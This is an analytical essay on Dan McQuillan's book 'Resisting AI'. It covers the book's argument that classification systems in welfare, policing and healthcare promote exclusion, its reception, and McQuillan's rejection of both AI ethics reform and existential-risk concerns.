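# Dan McQuillan's "Resisting AI": its case against AI ethics and existential-risk thinking

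## The book, its author and its readers

*Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence* is a short book by Dan McQuillan, who lectures in creative and social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London. McQuillan argues that artificial intelligence, as governments and companies use it, deepens inequality and makes authoritarian politics easier, and that workers and communities should organise against it. Bristol University Press published the paperback on 15 July 2022, according to Open Library, four and a half months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots were not yet a mass product, which helps explain why McQuillan wrote mostly about systems that score and sort people, such as software that rates a defendant's risk or a patient's likelihood of misusing opioids.

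According to Goldsmiths' announcement of *Resisting AI*, McQuillan took a physics degree at Oxford and a doctorate in experimental particle physics at Imperial College London, then made a career in work on people's rights. *Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan* (Andrus and tang, 2022) recounts that he created Amnesty International's first digital directorate and founded a citizen science project for young people in Kosovo. *Resisting AI* draws on some seven years of academic writing. Goldsmiths' list of his publications includes "Algorithmic States of Exception" from 2015, "Non-fascist AI" from 2019 and a chapter on mutual aid from 2021. The newest items, from 2025 and 2026, include several on "decomputing", a programme he developed after the book.

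Four of the book's seven chapters are critique and three set out alternatives. The critique covers how machine learning works, the damage it does, its similarity to bureaucracy and its uses in a crisis. The alternatives include feminist and decolonial ideas about knowledge, councils of workers and residents, and technology for the common good. Based on the page numbers in Open Library, the critique takes up 94 pages and the alternatives 45.

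### AI ethics and AI safety around 2022

When the book came out, two groups of researchers were already working on what could go wrong with AI. People in *AI ethics* develop principles, audits and fairness methods meant to make AI systems acceptable to the people they affect. They might check whether a hiring program turns down women more often than equally qualified men. People in *AI safety* do research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, including harm that could follow if humans lost control of them. Much of their concern is with *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They usually worry that this risk would come from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI able to do any intellectual task a human can.

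In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, a magazine essay he adapted from the book, McQuillan (2022) defines AGI a little differently, as a computer's ability to understand anything a human can. The change of verb matters because a safety researcher can worry about what a system can do without believing that it understands anything.

In the debates of those years, critics also used the term *ethics-washing* for when a company or government publishes ethical principles, or sets up an ethics board, to look responsible and avoid binding limits.

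The two camps did not get on. The journalist Kelsey Piper described them in a Vox article of August 2022, which the Genetic Literacy Project reposted as *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022). Piper found both kinds of team in universities and at the big AI companies, though fewer companies had people working on alignment, the problem of getting powerful systems to do what their makers want. Ethics researchers complained that alignment researchers ignored harms people already suffered and obsessed over ones that might never happen. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the article, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, a commenter answered for the safety side that ethics deals with bounded problems, whereas alignment has no clear solution and no limit to how badly things could turn out.

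That November the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson, newly on leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted in a talk that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant almost the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) takes this remark as a starting point in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. The wider public saw the split in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, and researchers who study AI's present harms objected that it gave too much space to speculative ones.

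Publication records fit these anecdotes. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. This partly reflects the size of each camp, since members of a large group will mostly collaborate with each other by chance. But they also found that researchers from opposite camps were farther apart in the network as a whole. The subject matter is less clearly divided. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers, contrasts the ethics literature's long attention to injustice and tangible harm with the safety literature's effort to anticipate dangers from growing capabilities, but identifies several research problems they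 share.

McQuillan belongs to neither the AI ethics camp nor the existential-risk camp. He writes about subjects familiar to ethics researchers (welfare, policing, race and insecure work) but has little faith in their field's remedies. In the Introduction, he sets superintelligence aside to look at "the narrower reality of what AI technologies actually do".

### What McQuillan claims

McQuillan defines AI as a "layered and interdependent arrangement of technology, institutions and ideology", and calls the whole arrangement an *apparatus*. The technology is mainly deep learning, in which a program adjusts a many-layered network until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The institutions are the welfare offices, police forces, hospitals and employers that act on those outputs. The ideology is a set of assumptions, some of them unstated, about how to tell people apart and what they are worth.

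On this definition, the same network can belong to two quite different apparatuses, and a network that sorts images of galaxies has little in common with one that sorts benefit claimants. So proof that a model is accurate doesn't by itself answer McQuillan's complaint, much of which is about what an institution does with the result.

The definition is also broad in the technology it covers. McQuillan acknowledges that some of his case studies involve older algorithms without machine learning, and he extends the argument to any future system that offers statistical optimisation as a cure for social problems. This means the argument can still apply after deep learning is replaced, but it also makes the argument less specific. McQuillan holds that political effects arise when "concrete technical characteristics" of AI meet the right social conditions. If a plain scoring formula can produce the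 same cruelty, we learn little from his case about the characteristics of deep learning in particular.

McQuillan argues that applied AI amplifies existing inequalities and injustices and, if nobody stops it, leads to an algorithmic form of authoritarianism. He says that AI's core operations mean it "lends itself to 'fascization'", his word for a drift towards fascist solutions that can begin well before anything fascist exists. Readers may take the subtitle to claim more than he intends, since he denies any deterministic link between AI and fascism and writes of the book that "it's not saying that AI is fascist". A plausible early case of fascization would be an office that uses a score to label some claimants undeserving, without giving reasons or allowing appeals, even if everyone working there voted for a liberal party.

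McQuillan borrows the scholar Roger Griffin's (1993) definition of fascism as "palingenetic ultranationalism". *Palingenetic* refers to rebirth. Fascists believe that the nation has sunk into decadence and must recover its glorious past, by violence if necessary (McQuillan thinks violence is inevitable). *Ultranationalism* bases membership of the nation on ethnic community, so citizenship is not enough. McQuillan argues that such ideas win a mass following only in a deep crisis that ordinary politics seems unable to solve. Following the historian Robert Paxton, he adds that fascists reach power only when established elites decide they need fascist help to keep their own position. He writes that these crises bring "a sense of existential risk", meaning a society's fear for its own survival, not the risk from AGI that readers from AI safety may have in mind.

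In McQuillan's account, governments can present AI as a solution to the crisis, and elites can use it to hold on to what they have. He compares its effect to "metapolitics", a term some on the far right use for changing the culture first so that politics will follow. As offices get used to ranking people, the next, harsher ranking seems more normal.

The definition of fascism seems to fit the argument only in part. The Introduction ties AI to ultranationalism through software that separates "us and them" and makes the difference look innate, but it doesn't link machine learning to a myth of national rebirth. "Authoritarian" or "exclusionary" therefore seems a better-supported name for the danger than "fascist", unless a movement that already believes in such a myth adopts the tools. McQuillan would probably answer that such movements are easy to find, and he does point to the rise of fascist-influenced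 parties in many countries.

A claim about a tendency is also hard to refute. If a country spread AI through its public services and remained a healthy democracy, a defender of McQuillan could still say that the crisis had not yet come. It would be fairer to test the claim against the effects of particular systems. If scoring systems in overstretched welfare states widened people's access to help about as often as they narrowed it, that would be strong evidence against McQuillan.

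### Reception

Reviewers in communication studies and the humanities mostly welcomed the book. Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024), in *Dan McQuillan, Resisting AI*, a review for the *International Journal of Communication*, praised it as "politically vigorous and intellectually rigorous" and as an almost encyclopedic summary, while granting that most of the criticisms in its first part had already appeared elsewhere. Cabello Fernández-Delgado disagreed with McQuillan about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which McQuillan thinks will do little to curb the extraction of data. The review's counterexample is Meta, which had held back its Threads platform from the EU. The reviewer believed this was largely for fear of lawsuits by the campaign group noyb. Delaying a social network is not closely comparable to welfare scoring, but the example does show regulation changing what a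 very large company does. Cabello Fernández-Delgado also raises the possibility of abandoning the term "artificial intelligence", given how much hidden human labour goes into the product.

In a review for the Orwell Society, *Resisting AI* (2022), Rossi found the book's argument convincing and the technology clearly explained. But Rossi had a practical doubt, because years of full-time work while raising a family had left little time to be an active citizen, and many others McQuillan would like to see in councils live the same way.

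McKane Andrus came to the book from inside the field it criticises, having spent two and a half years at the Partnership on AI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. While there, Andrus had often wanted a general theory of why AI hurts people, rather than a list of faults to fix one at a time. Andrus and tang thought McQuillan had supplied one with his idea of "resonances", the ways in which a technique's operations suit a political order. For example, a classifier separates cases, and an institution short of money wants to separate the deserving from the undeserving. But the two reviewers found no clear picture in the book of what technologists should build or do next.

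Nathan Schneider, reviewing the book in *Information & Culture* after ChatGPT had appeared, respected its critique but placed its alternatives "more in the realm of optimism than well-grounded hope". He suspected that many readers would not recognise their own experience with chatbots in an account of AI as a machinery of exclusion. Still, he thought McQuillan was right to direct attention to policing, borders and credit scores. David Golumbia also reviewed the book, in *Critical AI* in October 2023. The sharpest objections came from Stürmer and Carrigan (2023), who found too little technical analysis behind the social claims, and from Toni Selkälä, who called the book more a manifesto than a theory.

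Some admirers put the thesis more strongly than McQuillan, who expressly disowns the claim that AI is inherently fascist. Goldsmiths told readers that the book shows AI to be "harmful by nature". George (2024), in *Dan McQuillan, RESISTING AI*, an enthusiastic review for the journal *PULSE*, writes of fascist dangers "intrinsic to its use". Cabello Fernández-Delgado is more careful and repeats McQuillan's disclaimer. Critics who rebut the claim that AI is inherently fascist are therefore not rebutting McQuillan's own position.

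Podcasts brought the book's argument to audiences well beyond universities. In a post on the publisher's blog a year after publication, McQuillan and Megson-Smith (2023) reported 12,000 plays for McQuillan's episode of *This Machine Kills* and 37,000 downloads for his episode of *TrashFuture*. A video interview on *Machine Learning Street Talk*, a programme broadly in favour of AI, drew over 12,000 views. These figures measure the shows' audiences, not the book's readership, and the post they come from ends by inviting readers to order the book.

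The post gives more detail about who took up the book. An activist bookshop in Philadelphia sold out of it, and someone else in the city started a reading group. A worker at a digital agency in Malmö used its arguments in a presentation to small businesses. A centre for AI and human rights in South Asia told McQuillan that the book had greatly influenced its founding. The French activist group Tous Dehors translated parts of it, the filmmaker Hito Steyerl referred to it in a Berlin talk, and the Slovenian artist Sanela Jahić commissioned a text from McQuillan for an exhibition in Ljubljana. McQuillan and his publisher chose which anecdotes to tell, but later evidence is consistent with them. A Turkish translation came out in 2024, and Çetin (2026), in *Yapay Zekaya Direnmek*, recommended the book as a resource for critical studies of AI. Academics also used it in 2024. Van Toorn and Soldatić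 took up its comparison with eugenics in an article on digital welfare, and Williamson drew on it in writing about AI in education.

AI safety researchers seem not to have responded to the book. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where they do much of their public arguing, appear to have no post devoted to it. Outside critics do sometimes get a reply there. After the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow published *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* in June 2026, a reader who had just taken an introductory course on AGI strategy responded with *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* (2026), noting that neither site seemed to have any other thread about Doctorow's book. Safety researchers may have passed over McQuillan's book partly because its Introduction gives them so little to answer. It names the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart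 Russell as people who take superintelligence seriously and says that AI is important for other reasons, but it doesn't argue that they are wrong.

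## How the book argues from statistical classification to political exclusion

McQuillan's argument starts with what a classifier does and ends with a state that leaves some of its people to die. The steps in between involve an underfunded office, an unexplained refusal and staff who stop questioning the system they use. The early steps need technical evidence and the later ones need evidence about institutions, so a reader can accept the early steps and still doubt the conclusion.

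### From correlation to rationing

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories after training on past examples, such as old benefit claims that investigators labelled honest or fraudulent. McQuillan explains in *Non-Fascist AI* (2019) that during training, an objective function measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones, and the program adjusts its internal numbers to reduce that distance. The result is a set of correlations. If people who moved house often were common among the fraud cases, the model will give a higher fraud score to anyone who moves often, including people who moved because they lost a tenancy.

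In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid* (2021), McQuillan contrasts machine learning with traditional statistics, which tries to model the process that produced the data and to estimate the error. Machine learning aims only to make predictions that hold up on new data. He argues that even when an engineer can tell which inputs drove a score, this doesn't show what caused the behaviour. The prediction target is usually a proxy too. For example, an office's records include only the fraud its investigators found, which depends on where they looked.

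In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the score is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of the facts on file plus a constant. Training sets the weights. Somebody then picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the cases that score exactly 0.5 form the *decision boundary*, which separates people the office will treat differently. A deep network can learn a far more complicated boundary, but somebody still has to choose the threshold. That choice is partly about money because it determines how many people the office investigates.

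McQuillan connects AI's classifications to politics through public budgets. After the 2008 financial crash, public bodies had to meet rising demand with less money, and he argues that a technology for ranking people looked like a solution. He cites the British government's 2017 "Transformation Strategy", which promised more automation with the help of AI and, in his view, avoided democratic debate by presenting the change as technical. In a 2022 interview, ResearchPod's *Developing AI for an anti-fascist future*, he said that AI produces nothing itself but is very good at allocating and withholding things at scale. Used this way, statistical classification sorts people into the deserving and the undeserving.

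This is probably the strongest step in the argument, because an office that has to turn people away needs some rule for doing it. But such offices used points systems, waiting lists and caseworkers' hunches before they had models. To show that a model makes things worse, McQuillan would need to compare it with those older methods.

### An invented benefits office

An invented example can separate the mathematics from the benefits office's actions. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1,000 of them (1%) are committing fraud. A model flags 90% of the fraudulent claimants and 5% of the honest ones. The office could instead choose a stricter threshold, at which the model flags 60% of the fraudulent claimants and 1% of the honest ones.

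| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 4,950 of 99,000 | 990 of 99,000 |
| Total flagged | 5,850 | 1,590 |
| Honest share of those flagged | 85% | 62% |

At the looser threshold, the office could truthfully describe the model as 95% accurate, since it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claimants correctly. Yet 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to one, so the small share of honest claimants it flags includes more people than the large share of fraudulent ones it catches. This would happen even with unbiased data and well-meaning staff. The stricter threshold flags 3,960 fewer honest people but misses another 300 fraudulent claims.

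The same model can lead to different outcomes for the 4,950 honest people, depending on what the office does next. If it keeps paying them and makes a ten-minute phone call to each, most of them lose ten minutes. If it stops their payments for eight weeks while it investigates, they lose a combined 39,600 weeks of income, and some may lose their homes.

The model also does better than chance. If the office had picked 5,850 people at random, it would have investigated about 5,790 honest claimants and caught about 60 fraudsters. A defender of the system could fairly point this out if the office was already investigating as many people, as harshly, before it bought the model. McQuillan's emphasis on scale suggests that cheap scoring tempts an office to investigate more people and to treat them more harshly.

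Real systems can have a worse ratio. Anson's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'* describes a study that evaluated an opioid risk score from Epic, a medical records company, using more than 700,000 American primary care patients. The score rated 2,665 of them as high risk, and 185 of those (7%) had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder within a year. So did 2,177 patients rated as low risk.

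### Exclusion without reasons

McQuillan calls what happens to people who are wrongly flagged the *algorithmic state of exception*. Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party, argued in the 1920s that the sovereign may suspend the law in an emergency for the public good. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben later studied such suspensions, from martial law to the detention camp at Guantanamo Bay, and argued that their hallmark is action that has the force of law without being law. In *Algorithmic States of Exception*, McQuillan (2015) applied this idea to prediction. His model case is the American no-fly list. People usually discover they are on it when they try to board a plane, and they can find out whether they have been removed only by trying again.

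McQuillan argues that algorithms will produce partial and continuous states of exception. Someone crosses a statistical threshold, loses access to a service, and can't find out why or whom to ask. He thinks privacy and data protection law can't fix this, because predictive systems hide their inferences, so nobody can argue about the evidence in the open, and because a state of exception is by definition a space where legal distinctions no longer work.

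The second reason assumes the conclusion. Schmitt's exception requires a sovereign who decides to suspend the law, and nobody at the invented benefits office has done that. A tribunal may still hear appeals, even if the claimant doesn't know what to appeal against. "Denial of due process" describes this harm at least as well, and it still allows for some ordinary remedies, such as a duty to give reasons and to keep paying benefits during an appeal.

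The first reason depends on the system, and NarxCare, the book's best-documented case, doesn't support it in the way McQuillan expected. NarxCare is an American platform that shows doctors and pharmacists scores based on a patient's prescription history. McQuillan called it an opaque machine learning system that trawls medical and other records. He reported that people with painful conditions such as endometriosis had been refused opioids, sometimes because drugs for a sick dog were recorded under the owner's name.

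In September 2023 the maker, Bamboo Health, released technical documentation. According to *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026), it shows that the overdose score comes from a basic logistic regression whose inputs include dose and the number of prescribers and pharmacies. A vet's prescription could easily raise such a count. In its *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*, Bamboo Health says that there are ten inputs and that the platform has never held medical claims or records of sexual assault. This denial bears on McQuillan's statement that "these systems" have treated past sexual abuse as a predictor of addiction, but it covers only Bamboo Health's own product, and McQuillan's wording doesn't identify the product he had in mind.

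The score's formula is published and fits on one page, but outsiders still cannot verify it because the company keeps parts of its method private for commercial reasons and the tool has not been legally required to pass a premarket review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical regulator. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the model with California's prescription records and a large insurance database. Precision, the share of flagged patients who really have the outcome, was between 0.01 and 0.32 in their versions, compared with the 0.75 that the company reports. They warn against a direct comparison, because the company trained its model on overdose deaths, while they had to use treatment for addiction or recorded opioid-related harms.

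A campaign group, the Center for U.S. Policy, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to take NarxCare off the market. A lawyer told Axios that treating the software as a medical device might have brought the agency into conflict with state laws (*FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device*, 2023). According to Anson, the FDA rejected the petition on procedural grounds. Bamboo Health says more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains now use the platform.

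### Thoughtlessness

Bamboo Health tells clinicians never to use its scores as the sole reason for refusing a drug. McQuillan's account of *algorithmic thoughtlessness* explains why such advice may not help much. He takes the idea from Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher who reported on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. In *Non-Fascist AI* he describes thoughtlessness as an inability to criticise instructions, a failure to reflect on consequences and a belief that a correct ordering is being carried out. He worries more that people's existing tendency to act automatically will increase than that machines will become tyrants.

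In his 2015 paper, McQuillan describes a Chicago analysis that produced a "heat list" of 420 people likely to be involved in a shooting. A police commander visited people on the list to warn them. When critics accused the police of discriminating against Black residents, officials pointed to the mathematical nature of the analysis. In opioid prescribing, doctors also have an incentive to defer to the score. Many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the database under threat of professional sanction, and the system also analyses their own prescribing. A doctor is therefore safer refusing a patient with a high score than using their own judgement and being wrong.

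The evidence doesn't call for a comparison nearly as extreme as Eichmann, because fear of losing a licence explains the doctor's behaviour without any belief in a correct ordering. But McQuillan is still right that putting a person "in the loop" protects nobody if that person has no time, information or incentive to disagree.

### Airbnb and ShotSpotter

McQuillan expects exclusions like these to spread as "redlining", the old practice of denying services to people in certain neighbourhoods, often on racial lines. His example is Airbnb's "trait analyzer", software that scores a guest before confirming a booking. The company's patent describes combining traits such as narcissism and neuroticism, along with involvement in sex work, with data on the person's associates. But a patent describes what a company might build, and McQuillan concedes that Airbnb would not confirm why it had banned guests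 with excellent reviews. In August 2022 Airbnb announced that it was screening North American bookings for likely parties. It named more ordinary factors, such as a guest's history on the site, the length of the stay and the distance from home.

ShotSpotter fits the argument less neatly, because it classifies sounds rather than people. Microphones pick up bangs, software flags likely gunshots, and a human analyst makes the final decision. McQuillan objects that the system sends police into communities of colour expecting an armed suspect, and he links it to the killing of thirteen-year-old Adam Toledo in Chicago in 2021. Even a perfectly accurate detector would pose this danger, which comes from where the city put the microphones and how the officers arrived. Chicago switched the system off in September 2024, after its mayor declined to renew the contract. PredPol, a crime-forecasting product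 McQuillan also discusses, was later renamed Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023.

### Who is left to die

The last step uses the postcolonial philosopher Achille Mbembe's term *necropolitics*, which means power exercised by deciding who may live and who is left to die. As McQuillan applies it, nobody has to give an order to kill. A state makes housing or healthcare scarce, sorts people by how much they seem to deserve, and treats the resulting deaths as regrettable. He adds the image of a "virtual camp", an exclusion that follows people through successive automated decisions instead of holding them in one place.

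To see how that could work with the invented figures, suppose a landlord, a hospital and a bank each use their own score, each score wrongly flags 5% of honest people, and their mistakes are unrelated. About 12 of the 99,000 honest claimants would then be wrongly flagged by all three. If all three institutions bought the same score, they would all flag the same 4,950. An error that might be tolerable at one institution would then shut those people out of all three services, although no single institution had become harsher.

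McQuillan's main evidence that exclusion can be deadly comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. British guidelines in the first wave classed patients with autism or learning disabilities as "frail", which gave them lower priority for ventilators, and some doctors sent blanket do-not-resuscitate notices to disabled people. People wrote both, and McQuillan doesn't suggest that a classifier was involved. Meanwhile, researchers built hundreds of AI tools to predict who had the virus or would become seriously ill. Reviewers found that none made a real difference and that some could have done harm. They blamed poor data and clashing research standards, an explanation McQuillan considers too shallow.

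Neither fact shows AI deciding who dies. The guidelines are evidence that institutions will rank lives without software, and the failed tools suggest that software did this badly. McQuillan can use the guidelines to warn about who might buy better tools, but the final step of his argument is then a forecast. His wording obscures this, because he calls the line between those who live and those who must be allowed to die the "most fundamental decision boundary", using a technical term as a metaphor for a political choice.

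Opioid scoring supports McQuillan's argument better than the pandemic does. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist at the group that petitioned the FDA, told Anson that an overestimated risk may lead doctors to cut a patient's drugs or abandon the patient, which could raise the chance of an overdose. Wrongly flagging a patient could then lead directly to a death, though Webster describes only a possible mechanism and doesn't count cases.

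### How well the steps join

Stürmer and Carrigan think the technical and political halves of the book are poorly connected. They praise its explanations of machine learning but find that its politics rarely goes beyond the twentieth century's anti-fascist critique of bureaucracy, and they question how far the book is about AI at all. George disagrees and calls its technical understanding robust. Both views can be right, since a book can explain neural networks well and then make an argument that doesn't depend on them. The NarxCare case supports Stürmer and Carrigan, because the harm McQuillan reported involved a ten-input formula of a kind that long predates deep learning.

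They also complain that McQuillan doesn't explore better uses, such as fairer allocation of resources. The invented office could use the same sort of model to find people who are owed a benefit and haven't claimed it. The model would still draw a decision boundary, but the people on the far side of it would get a letter offering money. McQuillan has an answer in *Non-Fascist AI*, where he says that society should raise up whole populations instead of targeting individuals. That is a reasonable argument for universal benefits, but it applies as much to a caseworker picking out individuals with a card index as to a neural network.

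Selkälä (2022) is harsher in *Healthily futile*, accepting that much about AI is worrying but objecting to "nightmarish visions of Big Brother" and warning against criticising a caricature. McQuillan rejects Selkälä's description of the book as a manifesto. He and Megson-Smith write in a post that it "isn't a programme or a manifesto" and that its role is to give people a language and some substance for their convictions. The charge of caricature seems unfair to the chapters on how classifiers work, but fairer to the passages on camps, where the book's analogies go further than its cases support.

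### Generative models and the DOGE contract reviews

McQuillan's argument about classification systems doesn't automatically apply to models that generate text. His claim that AI produces nothing was already doubtful in 2022, and it can't be true of programs that draft letters and write software. When someone asks a chatbot to explain a tax form, they don't have to meet a threshold, and nobody is excluding them.

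McQuillan's best answer is a case in which officials used a language model as a classifier. According to his *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the second Trump administration's cost-cutting body, set out to review all 76,000 Department of Veterans Affairs contracts within 30 days and had a tool ready by the second day. They gave an ordinary language model written instructions to label each contract "munchable", meaning fit for cancellation, or not. The instructions exempted infrastructure that directly supported patient care, but not diversity and inclusion work.

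Several steps of the original argument reappear here, including an institution intent on cuts, a dividing line and a pace that discourages thought. At more than 2,500 contracts a day, nobody could have checked the labels very carefully. McQuillan adds that a language model understands nothing, but his objection doesn't depend on that claim, because even a very capable model would have applied the same instructions.

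The chain begins differently here, though, because a person wrote the rule against diversity contracts into the model's instructions, rather than the model learning it from correlations in old data. The politics are easier to see than in a trained classifier, since anyone who obtains the instructions can read them and object, even if it remains unclear why the model judged a particular contract as it did. The case therefore supports McQuillan's view of what institutions do with AI better than it supports the view that exclusion arises from the mathematics of learning.

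### Does AI widen inequality overall?

In the book's Introduction, McQuillan makes a claim about AI's "net effect" on inequality, so examples of harm alone can't establish it. In his post with Megson-Smith, he predicts that generative AI will also reinforce disparities if it stays on its current course. Education would be a useful test, because a tutor, unlike a fraud score, is meant to help the people it is used on. Suppose that an AI tutor raised maths scores throughout a poor country's schools, and that the strongest pupils gained most.

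McQuillan could point out that the gap inside the classroom had grown, but the gap between those pupils and pupils in richer countries might have narrowed. Whether inequality rose or fell would depend on which people one compared, and the word "net" doesn't specify the comparison.

Evidence that a tutor did harm wouldn't settle the matter either. If university students with access to one earned lower grades on average, the average wouldn't show whether poorer or richer students had lost more. If the harm fell mainly on the most advantaged students, it would reduce inequality, but in a way almost no one would want.

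## Why McQuillan rejects both AI ethics and existential risk

McQuillan expects neither fairer scores nor government regulation to do much to stop scoring systems from pushing people out of services. He also scorns the fear that a much more powerful AI could wipe out humanity. He thinks ethics experts, regulators and people who warn of extinction all leave the same institutions in charge.

### Ethics principles and recuperation

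An ethics review usually begins after an institution has decided to score people. The model at the invented benefits office wrongly flagged 4,950 honest claimants. If an auditor found that it flagged honest migrants twice as often as other honest people, the office could retrain it until both rates were 5%. The model would then pass the audit, and migrants would be better off. But the office would still stop payments to 4,950 honest people, because nobody had asked the auditor whether it should stop anyone's payments because of a score.

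McQuillan also thinks companies can benefit from their critics. Goldsmiths' *AI's deep political project revealed in new documentary* reports that he dismisses ethical AI and "AI for good" as "comforting narratives". He calls the process behind them a "recuperation of resistance", in which the industry absorbs a criticism, presents itself as responsible or safety-conscious, and keeps expanding. This is broader than ethics-washing, where a company never meant to accept limits, because recuperation can happen even when managers and the critics they hire are sincere.

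Google's record fits this description fairly well. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, and nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. More concretely, the protest also led Google to let the Maven contract lapse.

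### Can liberal states restrain AI?

McQuillan distrusts the governments that would write binding AI laws, even though such laws would avoid the weakness of voluntary pledges. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview* (2023), he said state regulation had a slim chance of stopping the worst abuses, because he sees a continuity between liberal and fascist government. The Nazis took inspiration from American segregation laws and from Spanish and British colonial concentration camps, and they came to power through elections. He also expects future governments to be "more fascistic" than present ones, so he doesn't want to rely on them for protection.

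This history shows that liberal states can do terrible things and that fascists can capture them, but not that courts cannot stop a scoring system. The Nazis crushed the unions, the free press and the opposition parties within months of taking office, which suggests that these institutions were in their way.

Reformers can point to the Dutch case of SyRI, a system that let government bodies combine work, tax, debt, benefits and other records to identify people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups sued, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government stopped using the system and didn't appeal.

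The ruling poses a problem for McQuillan's view that privacy law can't deal with systems that hide their inferences. The Dutch state had refused to disclose its risk model, and the judges counted this secrecy against the state, since neither they nor the people affected could check how the system worked. Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, submitted a brief against SyRI. McQuillan cites Alston's work on digital welfare to support his own argument.

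McQuillan could still claim part of the victory, because a union and campaigners, not a regulator, brought the case. The court objected to this law's lack of safeguards but didn't forbid governments to score people for fraud. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a wider data-sharing law that campaigners had nicknamed "Super SyRI". The case shows that law can be useful here, but it also suggests that people may have to win similar challenges more than once.

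### What McQuillan has said about extinction

*Resisting AI* sets existential risk aside with little argument. In his essay adapted from the book, McQuillan brings up AGI in a passage about eugenics, the movement to "improve" the human population by controlling who has children. He notes that the Victorian eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed regression and correlation, which machine learning still uses. He then calls the concept of AGI "inseparable from historical efforts to rationalize racial superiority". He is attacking the idea of ranking minds here and doesn't discuss whether an advanced system could escape human control.

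His position hardened after ChatGPT appeared. In July 2023, in the post he wrote with Megson-Smith, he called the existential threat from AI "a bullshit concern" that distracts from the harm generative AI will do to marginalised groups. By 2026 he was linking the people who raise the concern to eugenics. He appears in *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary by Valerie Veatch that played at Sundance. According to Goldsmiths, the film traces a lineage from the eugenicists to Silicon Valley founders, billionaire funders and "AI safety gurus". McQuillan says the link to eugenics "is not metaphorical".

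### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Many critics shared McQuillan's complaint in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "purely hypothetical".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all of these in the style of the *New York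 Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated which outcomes AI could cause, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

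One result in the second experiment favoured McQuillan. Extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few would probably look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. The corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They repeated the measurement in the larger third experiment and found a rise of 0.11 points, well within what chance could produce. Their article's title therefore makes a slightly stronger claim than the data support. Their summary, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, is more accurate.

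The experiments count against the idea that ordinary readers stop caring about biased software when they hear about extinction. They are weaker evidence about governments. Ministers have limited time and research funders have limited budgets, so extinction could displace welfare scoring on official agendas even if voters still cared about both. Zoe Kleinman (2026), a BBC journalist who attended the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, recalls in *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* that it focused on the most serious threats imaginable. But without those threats, the British government might not have held a summit at all. To support his claim, McQuillan would need evidence that money or legislative time moved from present harms to extinction.

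Talking about extinction may also be a poor way to distract the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns based on extinction have failed to mobilise the public lastingly, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, safety campaigners have a practical reason to talk about the harms McQuillan cares about.

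A better objection could be built from McQuillan's discussion of *securitisation*, in which politicians present something as a threat to society's existence so that the public will accept measures it would normally reject. He has refugees and benefit claimants in mind, but a government could use fear of AI in the same way, for example to justify secret dealings with a few favoured companies. Safety researchers can't answer this objection just by showing that the danger is real.

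### Does the ancestry of AGI matter?

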